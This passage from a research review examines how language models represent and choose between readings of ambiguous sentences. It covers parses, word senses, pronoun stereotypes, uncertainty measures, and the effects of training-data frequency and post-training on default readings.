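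*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) found a related pattern in larger, pretrained models (GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 32B). The activations for different senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late layers, where the models' predictions diverged most. Transplanting activations from one run of a model into another showed that the remaining late-layer differences determined the output. So activations can look similar and still lead to different predictions, which is another reason to be cautious about the "papango" result.

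These studies show models choosing between senses when something in the text favors one. They don't show whether the rejected sense remains available afterwards.

### Several parses at once

The best evidence that models keep alternative readings available comes from sentences that are ambiguous only partway through. "The employees understood the contract" could be a complete sentence, or it could continue with "would be changed very soon", which makes "the contract" the subject of a new clause. The two versions have different parses, or syntactic structures, and the next few words usually show which one the writer intends.

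In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) had GPT-2 and an older recurrent network complete each of these fragments 100 times, then used an automatic parser to sort the completions. The table shows the average share of GPT-2's completions that followed the less common parse.

| Fragment | Less common parse | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The employees understood the contract ... | "The contract" begins a new clause | 27% |
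| Even though the band left the party ... | "The party" begins the main clause | 3% |
| Mary thinks that the pants suit ... | "Suit" is a verb | About 40% |

GPT-2 had a default in all three cases, but its strength varied widely. At these average rates, ten samples would miss the less common parse only 4 percent of the time for fragments like the first (0.73¹⁰), but 74 percent of the time for fragments like the second (0.97¹⁰). Someone who drew ten samples for a fragment of the second kind would probably conclude that the model had only one parse. For fragments like the first, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced the less common parse's share from 27 to 23 percent, so the usual settings for generating text make the default look somewhat stronger than it is.

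The 3 percent reflects a preference, since GPT-2 could produce the less common parse when the text contained a cue for it. Adding a comma after "left", or a verb after "the party", made nearly all the completions follow that parse. When the verb was the only cue, however, about a quarter of completions mixed the two structures. One example is "Once the child played the piano was ours, it was somewhat expected", in which the piano seems to be both what the child played and what was ours. So a word that fits the less common parse doesn't guarantee that the model has adopted that parse consistently.

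Sampling also doesn't show what happens inside the model. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) examined Pythia 70M, a very small model, and Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as many separate features, most of them inactive at any one time. This makes it easier to find features with a recognizable role, such as one active mainly on the objects of verbs.

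In "After the politician signed the bill", the usual parse makes "the bill" the object of "signed", and the alternative makes it the subject of what follows, as in "the bill was ...". In Pythia, more than half the features for each parse were active on average. If every fragment activated features for only one parse, the two averages could add up to at most 100 percent, so some fragments must have activated features for both.

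Hanna and Mueller also changed the features directly. When they suppressed the object features, activated the subject features, and made related changes to features for the ends of clauses, Pythia's preference reversed. Changing the same number of random features did not reverse it. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the features help determine which parse the model follows. The account is still incomplete, since the features they identified did not closely reproduce the full model's behavior, and some had nothing to do with syntax.

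They also trained probes to recover parses from the activations, which gave some probability to both parses at every layer. By itself, that would be weak evidence, because a probe that can't detect which parse the model favors will also split its probability between them.

### What surprise does not show

Readers slow down sharply when a sentence turns out to have the less expected parse, as in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", which means the girl who was fed the lamb remained calm. Language models also give the unexpected word, here "remained", a lower probability, but not low enough to predict such a long delay. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* describes an experiment in which such sentences delayed readers by more than 300 milliseconds. GPT-2's probabilities predicted a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

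One possible reason is that models keep more parses available than people do. As with readings, a model's probability for the next word is an average over the available parses, weighted by how likely each parse is.

Suppose the usual parse has a probability of 0.9 and the alternative has a probability of 0.1, and that "remained" has a probability of 0.001 under the usual parse and 0.2 under the alternative. The overall probability of "remained" is then about 0.021. Without the alternative, it would be 0.001, and the word would be far more surprising.

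*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tested this idea, the Parse Multiplicity Mismatch Hypothesis, with recurrent neural network grammars, whose parses researchers can count and limit to anywhere from 1 to 1,000 in this study. Keeping fewer parses generally increased the predicted delays, which were largest with roughly 2 to 10 parses. With only one, the parses were so poor that the model assigned low probability even to the clear control sentences. But the predicted delays remained far shorter than those of human readers, even when the researchers removed every parse that fitted the correct interpretation.

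A model can therefore show little surprise at "remained" without having kept the correct parse, so GPT-2's mild surprise is not evidence that it had both parses available. The number of parses a model keeps is also a poor indicator of whether it kept both readings. Even with a limit of 1,000, the surviving parses often all belonged to the same wrong reading and differed only in details, such as whether more words would follow "the lamb" in the same phrase.

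### Alternatives that answers do not use

When a sentence is ambiguous partway through, the evidence suggests that models represent both readings. GPT-2's samples include both parses, and in Pythia, features for both are active and affect the next-word prediction. Models use both readings when predicting text, but may make little use of them when answering questions.

Hanna and Mueller tested this with Gemma 2. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The correct answer is no, because someone fed the boy the chicken. Gemma answered 83 percent of the questions correctly for one kind of sentence and 71 percent for another. The features that influenced its answers barely overlapped with those that had influenced its next-word predictions (0 and 0.2 percent), and changing the next-word prediction features had little effect on its accuracy.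 Many of the features that influenced its answers promoted "Yes" or "No" in general, including some that were active on phrases like "Of course".

A gap like this could explain how a model divides its predictions between two readings but answers as if there were only one. The evidence for this gap comes from a 2-billion-parameter model and a narrow set of sentences. Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognizing it, and they leave open whether any part of these models detects that the two parses conflict.

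It is less certain that models represent both readings of a complete sentence such as "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope." After the fragment "The employees understood the contract", the next word depends heavily on the parse, so keeping both parses helps a model predict it. After the full stop in the telescope sentence, most continuations are about as likely on either reading. Keeping both therefore helps less, and the model may never have determined who had the telescope.

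Researchers could test this by computing a direction for the difference between the readings, using unambiguous sentences in which Danny uses the telescope and others in which Andrei has it. If the ambiguous sentence fell well to one side, that would suggest a default. A position in the middle could mean that the model represents both readings, has an underspecified representation, or has no information about who had the telescope. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to look for separate features for each reading and check whether suppressing one of them changes how the model answers "Who had the telescope?"

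## Do frequencies in the training data explain default readings?

A model could favor one reading of the telescope sentence simply because people who write such sentences usually mean it. If so, the reading that writers meant more often should be the default, and the model should favor it only as strongly as its frequency warrants. The evidence is fairly good for the first prediction but poor for the second, partly because hardly anyone has counted how often writers meant each reading.

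### What prediction training rewards

In the earlier sum over readings, the probability of a continuation c after a sentence s, P(c | s), depends partly on the probability of each reading r, P(r | s). Training adjusts a model to lower the average of −log₂ P(c | s) over the passages in its data. If every continuation revealed the reading, that average would be lowest when P(r | s) equaled the share of writers who meant r by s.

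Suppose that 70 percent of writers mean reading A and 30 percent mean reading B. The average cost per sentence depends on how the model divides its probability:

70/30 split: −0.7 log₂ 0.70 − 0.3 log₂ 0.30 = 0.88 bits

99/1 split: −0.7 log₂ 0.99 − 0.3 log₂ 0.01 = 2.00 bits

Nearly all of the 2.00 bits comes from the writers who meant B, because the model gave B a probability of only 1 percent. An even split would give 1.00 bit, so a very strong default is worse here than no default.

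These figures follow from a general relation used in *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025). A model's expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the model's departure from it. Here the entropy is 0.88 bits, which no model can avoid, and the penalty for the 99/1 split is 1.12 bits.

A strong default is the better prediction when usage is lopsided. If 99 percent of writers mean A, the expected log loss is 0.08 bits for the 99/1 split and 0.53 bits for the 70/30 split. We therefore can't tell from a model's probabilities alone whether its default is too strong. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that any prediction a model makes is exactly right for one possible true distribution and badly wrong for another.

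### Why usage is hard to learn

Ordinary text seldom shows which reading of an underspecified sentence the writer intended. A model learns about intended readings only from passages where the surrounding text makes them clear, and those passages may not be typical.

Suppose 1,000 passages contain the telescope sentence. In 700 of them the writer means that Danny used the telescope, and in 300 that Andrei had it. Writers have little reason to state the expected meaning, so suppose that only 1 percent of the first group state theirs, compared with 5 percent of the second. The data then contains 7 statements that Danny had the telescope and 15 that Andrei did. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would give the statement about Andrei about twice the probability of the one about Danny, even though most writers meant that Danny had the telescope.

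The correction suggested earlier for the DUST experiments does not fully solve this problem, because it relies on sentences that state the reading outright. A writer who has just said who had the telescope has even less reason to say it again.

Exact sentences also rarely recur, so a model has to learn from similar ones. Suppose a "with" phrase describes an instrument in 95 percent of sentences about telescopes and 45 percent of sentences about umbrellas, and the data contains equal numbers of both. The overall rate is 70 percent. A model that splits its probability 70/30 for every sentence is calibrated on average, with an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that uses the separate rates for telescopes and umbrellas has an average loss of only 0.64 bits. Training on text therefore rewards attention to wording, and a model whose default ignores wording has failed to learn something it could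 have learned from the data.

Some distributions may be harder to learn than others. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyze contexts that k different tokens could follow with equal probability. They show that the number of such contexts a model's final layer can store is roughly proportional to

h × d / k

where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents each context and d is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of possible next tokens halves the capacity. It also slows the early stages of learning, since each token turns up less often. And because each training passage supplies only one next token, a sample from the true distribution, the model's probabilities stay noisy.

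"Ambiguity" here means a spread over tokens, not several readings. Dozens of words could follow the telescope sentence on either reading, so a second reading may barely change k. The noise that Zucchet and colleagues describe also scatters the probabilities of valid tokens around their correct values. That would make some defaults too strong and others too weak, so it does not explain why defaults would be too strong in general.

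Labeled datasets can introduce a more systematic error. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correct-Detect* that OntoNotes, a standard dataset for working out what pronouns refer to, gives each pronoun a single referent and has no label for ambiguity. If seven of ten annotators choose one referent for a sentence and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, training on that sentence rewards complete certainty even though three annotators disagreed. A model could therefore match the label frequencies perfectly and still be far too confident about what writers meant.

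### "May" and "must"

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested the frequency explanation directly in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*. "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation or a conclusion that someone has drawn from Alex's empty bedroom. "May" can express permission or possibility. In corpora of mostly written American English, "may" expresses possibility 83 percent of the time, and "must" expresses obligation 84 percent of the time.

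To see which sense a model had adopted, the researchers averaged its activations at the word "may" or "must" over labeled examples of each sense. They then assigned each new example to the sense whose average was more similar to the example's activations. One test set contained sentences from European Parliament proceedings and film subtitles, without earlier context. Another put each sentence after a context that 25 adults had confirmed as favoring the intended sense. The table shows how often the assigned sense was correct.

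| Model | Earlier context? | "May": possibility | "May": permission | "Must": obligation | "Must": conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 99% | 26% | 99% | 8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | No | 99% | 27% | 98% | 19% |
| RoBERTa | No | 99% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 95% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Yes | 100% | 90% | 93% | 93% |

Without context, GPT-2 and Pythia treated most examples as having the sense that is more common in writing. The test set's proportions do not explain this. "Must" expressed a conclusion in more of the examples than it expressed an obligation (637 to 417), yet both models leaned heavily towards obligation. With a helpful context, the lean almost disappeared.

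Without earlier context, RoBERTa did better than GPT-2 and Pythia, probably because it reads a sentence in both directions, while they could use only the words before "may" or "must". A default reading should matter most when a model has so little information.

Other results in the same study fit less well. On parents' speech to children, again without context, GPT-2 favored the other sense of "may". It was correct on 60 percent of permission examples and 27 percent of possibility examples, although that test had only 32 examples. The researchers also compared small models trained on speech to children with models of the same size trained on Wikipedia. Parents in one large collection of recordings used "must" for conclusions 65 percent of the time, the reverse of the pattern in writing. But the two small GPT-2 models performed almost identically on the "must" sentences from parliament and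 films, and neither clearly favored one sense. Başar and colleagues conclude that the smaller models were not consistently sensitive to the difference between the senses, so they may have been too weak to acquire any default.

The method also shows only which average an example is closer to, so an 8 percent success rate on conclusions does not mean that GPT-2 gave that reading a probability of 8 percent. The results therefore support the prediction about direction, at least for the larger models, but do not test the prediction about strength.

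### Pronouns and occupations

The best-known evidence about defaults and frequency comes from sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) wrote 15 such sentences, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female occupation. They swapped the occupations and changed the pronoun to make 60 versions, then tested each version three times on each of four chatbots of the time, using a new session for every test.

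The chatbots mentioned the ambiguity in only 5 percent of their answers. They were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". The order of the occupations made no significant difference.

As a control, the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse, because she was late". The models chose the person whose name matched the pronoun's gender 97 to 99 percent of the time, even when this went against the stereotype. So the models could produce either reading, and clear evidence in the sentence overrode the default.

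The choices correlated more strongly with people's ratings of how male or female each occupation seemed than with US employment figures. For "he", the rank correlation was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the employment figures, but for "she" the two were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. Kotek and colleagues had expected this pattern because training text reflects what people believe about occupations. But they did not measure frequencies in the training text, so the ratings are only a proxy for those frequencies.

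A worked example shows how strong a default based on frequency should be. Suppose that, in the training text, 90 percent of nurses and 40 percent of doctors are women, and that both are equally likely to be late. The probability that "she" is the nurse is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69

A model that answered in these proportions would give the same answer three times in a row only about 36 percent of the time (0.69³ + 0.31³). The chatbots that Kotek and colleagues tested did so 90 percent of the time. If every sentence had the same split, that consistency would require a split of about 97 to 3. Some pairs of occupations may well justify a split that extreme, and the chatbots' default settings may have reduced the variety of their answers. If neither explains the consistency, the default readings were stronger than the frequencies would justify.

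The chatbots' explanations do not help decide the matter. In otherwise identical sentences, one chatbot chose the professor for "he" and the teaching assistant for "she", and both times it said that the pronoun referred to the closest noun.

McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, removed occupations. Her sentences had a blank for the pronoun, as in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", and contained nothing that could reveal the person's gender. She notes that many words could fill such a blank, but only the one the writer used minimizes the training loss. That is true of any single passage, but over many passages the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text.

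Those proportions may differ from real-world ones. Girls and boys were about equally common in 1921, but if books and websites about that period mostly describe men, a model will learn to associate early dates with "he". McMilin calls this selection bias, because whether a person appears in the data depends on both gender and date. As she expected, "she" was generally more probable for more recent dates and for countries ranked higher for gender equality. Collecting more text in the same way would not remove the bias, since the text does not show who is missing from it.

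Changing the date shifted pronoun probabilities mainly when the sentence left the pronoun open. In "The doctor told the patient that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", it moved one model's probabilities by 9.3 percentage points. When "the man" replaced "the patient", they moved by 0.1 points. McMilin used this difference to detect whether a sentence settled the pronoun. On one benchmark, her method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on open and settled sentences) of about 84 percent with the two models it suited best.

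Models a thousand times larger showed much the same associations with dates and places, while post-training seemed to have the greatest effect. If training text were the only influence, post-training should matter much less. McMilin's sentences lack information rather than having two possible readings, so they show more about how frequencies supply missing information than about how they select a reading.

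### Newer evidence about pronouns

Later studies still find stereotyped defaults. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that almost all of 22 models overused "she" for stereotypically female occupations, while "he" dominated for stereotypically male ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) asked Google's Gemini, in Italian, to match pronouns to a manager and an assistant, and Gemini never matched "she" to the manager. Italian text must include some female managers, so their frequency would not justify a probability of zero.

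Several results fit the idea that models use frequencies in the training data to fill in whatever a sentence leaves open. Four models in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) were mostly more biased on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. *GRUFF* (2026) found less bias in German than in English and attributes this to German grammar, which marks gender on articles and nouns as well as pronouns. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) gives examples of sentences that models interpreted correctly until the researchers added the kinds of mistakes language learners make. The models then chose the stereotyped occupation in most of their answers. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

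Other results are harder to explain by frequency. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) showed four models images of people whose gender was unclear. About 92 percent of US hairdressers are women, but the models classified hairdressers as male 88 to 97 percent of the time. They also usually chose "male" for most other stereotypically female occupations. The captions they learned from may have different gender proportions from the workforce, or the models may default to "male" despite what they learned about particular jobs. Most of the models avoided mentioning gender when asked for a description instead of a forced choice.

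Even related models can have different defaults. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most probable pronoun for each occupation when there is no context.

| Model | Accountant | Architect | Carpenter | Cashier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | he | he | he | she |
| Llama 70B | they | they | they | she |
| Olmo 1B | he | he | he | he |
| Olmo 7B | she | she | he | she |
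| Olmo 13B | he | he | he | they |
| Olmo 32B | he | he | he | he |

One Olmo model uses "she" for architects, while the other three use "he". Models in one family usually learn from much the same text, so frequencies alone would not predict this. But a small difference in probability could change which pronoun is most likely, and the list does not show how close the alternatives were.

Shore and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with people on 1,930 sentences. About half were ambiguous, such as "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him". In the matching clear sentences, the verb favored one person. With the same instructions, people's answers changed much more between clear and ambiguous sentences than the models' did. All the human annotators gave the same answer for 21.6 percent of the clear sentences and 9.4 percent of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o gave the same answer in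 three runs for 43.5 percent of the clear sentences and 40.4 percent of the ambiguous ones, and Llama did so for 25.7 and 23.6 percent. The useful comparison is the size of the drop, because different people disagree more than one model does with itself.

How often GPT-4o flagged ambiguous pronouns depended heavily on the prompt. When Shore and colleagues asked only whom the pronoun referred to, GPT-4o answered 87.7 percent of the clear questions correctly and flagged 22.9 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt asked whether the context could resolve the ambiguity, GPT-4o flagged 99.6 percent of the ambiguous sentences but answered only 5.2 percent of the clear ones correctly. Frequencies in the training data alone cannot explain the increase in flagging, because the training data was the same for both prompts. They may still explain which person GPT-4o chose when it did choose one.

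The study also found a gender difference unrelated to stereotyped occupations. Each sentence used only male or only female names and pronouns, so gender gave no clue about which person the pronoun meant. With the instructions written for people, GPT-4o correctly interpreted 52.3 percent of the unambiguous sentences about men and 34.9 percent of those about women, while people scored 52.9 and 49.1 percent. This gap therefore does not reflect a preference for one reading. If frequency is responsible, it affects how well a model understands a sentence as well as which reading it prefers.

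### Does measured uncertainty track ambiguity?

If a model's probabilities match usage, its answers should vary more when a question has several common readings. Researchers have tested this mainly on factual questions, where it is easy to confuse ambiguity in the question with the model's ignorance of the answer.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested how well six measures of uncertainty separate ambiguous from clear questions in AmbigQA. One of the six was semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher value than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama 3.1 8B, the six measures scored 0.54 or 0.55, while classifiers trained on the model's activations scored 0.71 to 0.73.

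The low scores don't necessarily mean that the model had a strong default for every ambiguous question. It may also have been unsure of the answers to many clear questions, which would raise their scores too. In either case, variation in a model's answers is a poor guide to whether the question was ambiguous.

The measures were more useful for predicting errors, especially on clear questions. On ambiguous questions, high uncertainty was only weakly related to being wrong, because a model can give varied answers that are all acceptable. For example, the answer to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" is 256, or 21 if you count only the levels before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave a 73.8 percent chance of error for this question. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance fell to 0.0 percent.

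The overall gains were smaller than this example suggests. On AmbigQA with Qwen3 14B, adding estimated ambiguity to semantic entropy raised one ranking score from 0.42 to 0.51, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. Adding it to a predictor that already used all six measures raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.57. An answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted reading, so these scores do not measure whether the model chose the reading that a user would have meant.

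Tomov and colleagues tested uncertainty measures against estimated frequencies. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted how often each correct answer occurred together with the facts in the question. Elsa had 188 occurrences and Anna had 91, a 67/33 split. On questions like this, the usual measures were close to random at showing how far a model's probabilities were from the estimated ones. The question has one reading and two correct answers, so the result does not apply directly to default readings. But research on readings lacks this method of comparing a model with counts.

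Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, tried to isolate the uncertainty that comes from the question itself. Their method, ShaQ, has one language model find the unclear phrases in an input x and write possible clarifications C. A model then answers the question under each combination of clarifications, and the method groups the answers Y by meaning. It divides the total entropy into two parts:

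H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)]

I(Y; C | x) is the entropy that clarification removes, and the last term is the average entropy that remains afterward. If two clarifications are equally likely and each leads with certainty to a different answer, the total entropy is 1 bit and clarification removes all of it. The total is also 1 bit if the model guesses evenly between the same two answers whatever the clarification, but in that case clarification removes none of it.

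ShaQ then divides the removable entropy among the unclear phrases. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a riverbank. The phrases interact because a riverbank is very unlikely if the man is a bank robber. Suppose clarifying "the man" alone removes 0.6 bits, clarifying "the bank" alone removes 0.4, and clarifying both removes 0.8. "The man" then contributes 0.6 bits if it is clarified first and 0.4 (0.8 − 0.4) if it is clarified second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The value for "the bank" is 0.3, and the two values add up to the full 0.8 bits.

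With GPT-4, ShaQ separated ambiguous from clear AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for semantic entropy. With GPT-5.4 mini on AmbiEnt, the scores were 0.78 and 0.58. ShaQ's advantage over other methods that clarify the input was less consistent. With GPT-5.4 mini on AmbigQA, an earlier method that scores the input as a whole scored slightly higher than ShaQ, 0.65 to 0.64.

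These better scores do not show that the answering model was uncertain between the readings. ShaQ calculates the total entropy by averaging the model's answers to the clarified questions, so it does not need an answer to the original question. A model with a 99/1 default could therefore receive a high score, because the clarifications also elicit answers based on the reading it would otherwise rarely use. Comparing that average with the model's answers to the original question would be a good way to measure the default, but Lee and colleagues designed the method to find unclear phrases.

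### What corpus counts could settle

Frequency is a reasonable explanation of which reading is the default in many of these cases. It fits the results for "may" and "must", most of the pronoun studies, and the preference for the more common meaning in Regneri and colleagues' tests with invented words. It does not yet explain why some defaults are so strong, or why they sometimes barely change with the wording. Codegen, for example, gave near-identical extreme probabilities to AmP sentences of the same type.

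To test the explanation properly, researchers would need a model with public training data, such as Pythia. They could collect passages containing one kind of ambiguous sentence, have people judge from the whole passage what the writer meant, and compare how often each reading was intended with the model's probabilities for the same sentences without context. Annotators should see the text before each sentence as well as after it, so that the counts don't depend only on writers who later clarified what they meant.

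A simple equation could then describe the relationship between the model's odds and the odds in the corpus:

log(model's odds for A) = a + b × log(corpus odds for A)

If a is 0 and b is 1, the model matches usage. If b is greater than 1, the model exaggerates the corpus's preference. For a corpus split of 70/30, a b of 3 gives about 93/7, and a b of about 5.4 gives 99/1. If b is close to 0, the default depends little on frequency, and a determines which reading the model favors. The tendency to call hairdressers male might be an example of this.

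The researchers would also have to decide which frequency to count. A model could follow the statistics for "looked at someone with a telescope", for all "with" phrases after verbs of seeing, or for all "with" phrases. These counts lead to different predictions for unusual sentences. If the broadest count predicted the model's defaults best, that would explain why the defaults are insensitive to wording, but it would explain a 99/1 default only if usage across all "with" phrases was also close to 99/1.

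Even a close match would only be a correlation. Changing the proportions in the training text would provide stronger evidence, and it is feasible with small models like those of Regneri and colleagues. Researchers could give an invented word one meaning in 50, 70, 90 or 99 percent of its uses, train a model on each version of the text and measure how the default changes. They could also estimate b for a model before and after post-training. The pretraining text is the same in both cases, so if b rose from about 1 to 5, the extra confidence would have to come from post-training.

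## Does training models as assistants make them commit to one reading?

Post-training could make default readings stronger than usage justifies. Training a model to predict text pushes its probabilities to match usage, but training it on scored answers pushes it to always give the answer most likely to score well. Most evidence for this explanation comes from factual questions and creative writing, and only a few experiments have used underspecified requests.

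### How scoring concentrates probability

The scores in post-training can come from people who compare responses, a second model that imitates people's judgments, or a program that checks each response against a stored answer.

Suppose a model is asked, "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope. Who had the telescope?", and graders have Danny in mind 70 percent of the time and Andrei 30 percent. They give 1 point to an answer that matches their reading. A 70/30 split is the best possible prediction of what people mean, but a model that splits its answers this way averages 0.58 points (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always answers "Danny" averages 0.70.

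Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. The best policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the model before this training and r is the average reward for answer y to request x. In the telescope example, the two rewards differ by 0.4. If β is 1, the 70/30 split becomes about 78/22. If β is 0.1, it becomes more than 99/1. The strength of the default therefore depends partly on a training setting that has nothing to do with what speakers mean.

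### When guessing beats asking

A model could also ask who had the telescope. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know" or a request for clarification. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose guess has a probability p of being right then scores, on average,

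p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the result for a guess that is right 70 percent of the time.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would still come out slightly ahead.)

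Giving a clarifying question a score of zero undervalues it when it gets a useful reply. A grader could instead wait for the reply, score the final answer and subtract a small penalty for the extra turn. If the penalty is 0.1 and the model always answers correctly once it knows the reading, asking scores 0.90 and guessing scores 0.70. For a sentence that 95 percent of people read the same way, guessing scores 0.95 and asking still scores 0.90.

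Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. But the rewards used in training can differ from benchmark scoring. The argument assumes that developers choose training methods based on the benchmark scores they produce, which is plausible, but the paper does not measure this.

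The paper's formal analysis also leaves out ambiguity. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, the paper's definition does not count an answer about cellphones as an error, because nothing in the prompt shows which kind the user meant. Applying the argument to default readings is therefore an extrapolation, although the arithmetic is the same.

### Calibration before and after post-training

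The best-known evidence that post-training changes a model's probabilities is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct, but they matched less well afterward.

Rewards may not be the only cause of overconfidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which doesn't score the model's responses, also generally weakened calibration. Calibration suffered most with Alpaca, a training set with many similar examples, and worsened with longer training. LoRA did less harm than updating the whole model. Training on a narrow set of direct answers could therefore make a model overconfident before anyone scores its responses.

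*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. If this extends to ambiguous requests, a chat model might have a firm default reading for one phrasing and a different one for another.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were generally calibrated over the meanings of their answers. But on math problems, they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering. An experimenter who lets an assistant reason but makes a base model answer immediately could therefore mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of post-training.

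All of these comparisons used questions with accepted answers. They show that post-training can disturb a model's probabilities for facts, so it may also disturb its probabilities for readings, but none of them checked the probabilities a model gives to different readings against what speakers meant.

### Raters' preference for typical text

Graders could also strengthen a default when they consider two answers equally good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people prefer familiar, predictable text, so models trained on their preferences become less varied. They tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned the higher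 probability tended to be rated more helpful.

To describe this preference, the researchers add a term α log π₀(y | x) to the reward. The earlier formula then becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where r_true is how good the answer really is. If two answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them, and a γ above 1 widens the gap between them. If the model matched usage before this training, γ is the same quantity as b in the equation suggested earlier for comparing a model's odds with a corpus.

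The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With β at 0.1, the lower estimate would make γ 6.7 and turn a 70/30 split into more than 99/1. But they fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, correcting for this reduces γ to about 1.06, which changes the 70/30 split only to 71/29. The measured preference could therefore make one-word answers much less varied while hardly affecting long ones.

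The HelpSteer test also probably missed most disagreements about readings. A rater who assumes that Danny had the telescope will mark "Andrei" as incorrect, so the two answers would have different correctness ratings and would not form a pair.

There is good evidence that some post-trained models have very narrow output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that when prompts called for an even spread over several options, more than 94 percent of calls produced the same option. In some cases the favored option led by more than 14 on the natural-log scale, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

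A model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to produce others. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked directly for a US state, they repeatedly got the same few, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to the frequencies of state names in a large training corpus. In creative writing, asking for several responses with probabilities made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. An assistant that always gives one reading of a sentence might also give others if the prompt asked for several with probabilities.

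Post-training also does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match. It also cites evidence that the largest loss of variety comes during instruction tuning in some model families and during preference training in others. A general explanation based on raters' preferences would not predict that the largest loss comes during instruction tuning.

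### Underspecified questions at each stage of training

Mo and colleagues' translation experiment provides some direct evidence about ambiguous sentences. Instruction-tuned models showed less uncertainty than base models, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of rewards from the effect of imitating example answers.

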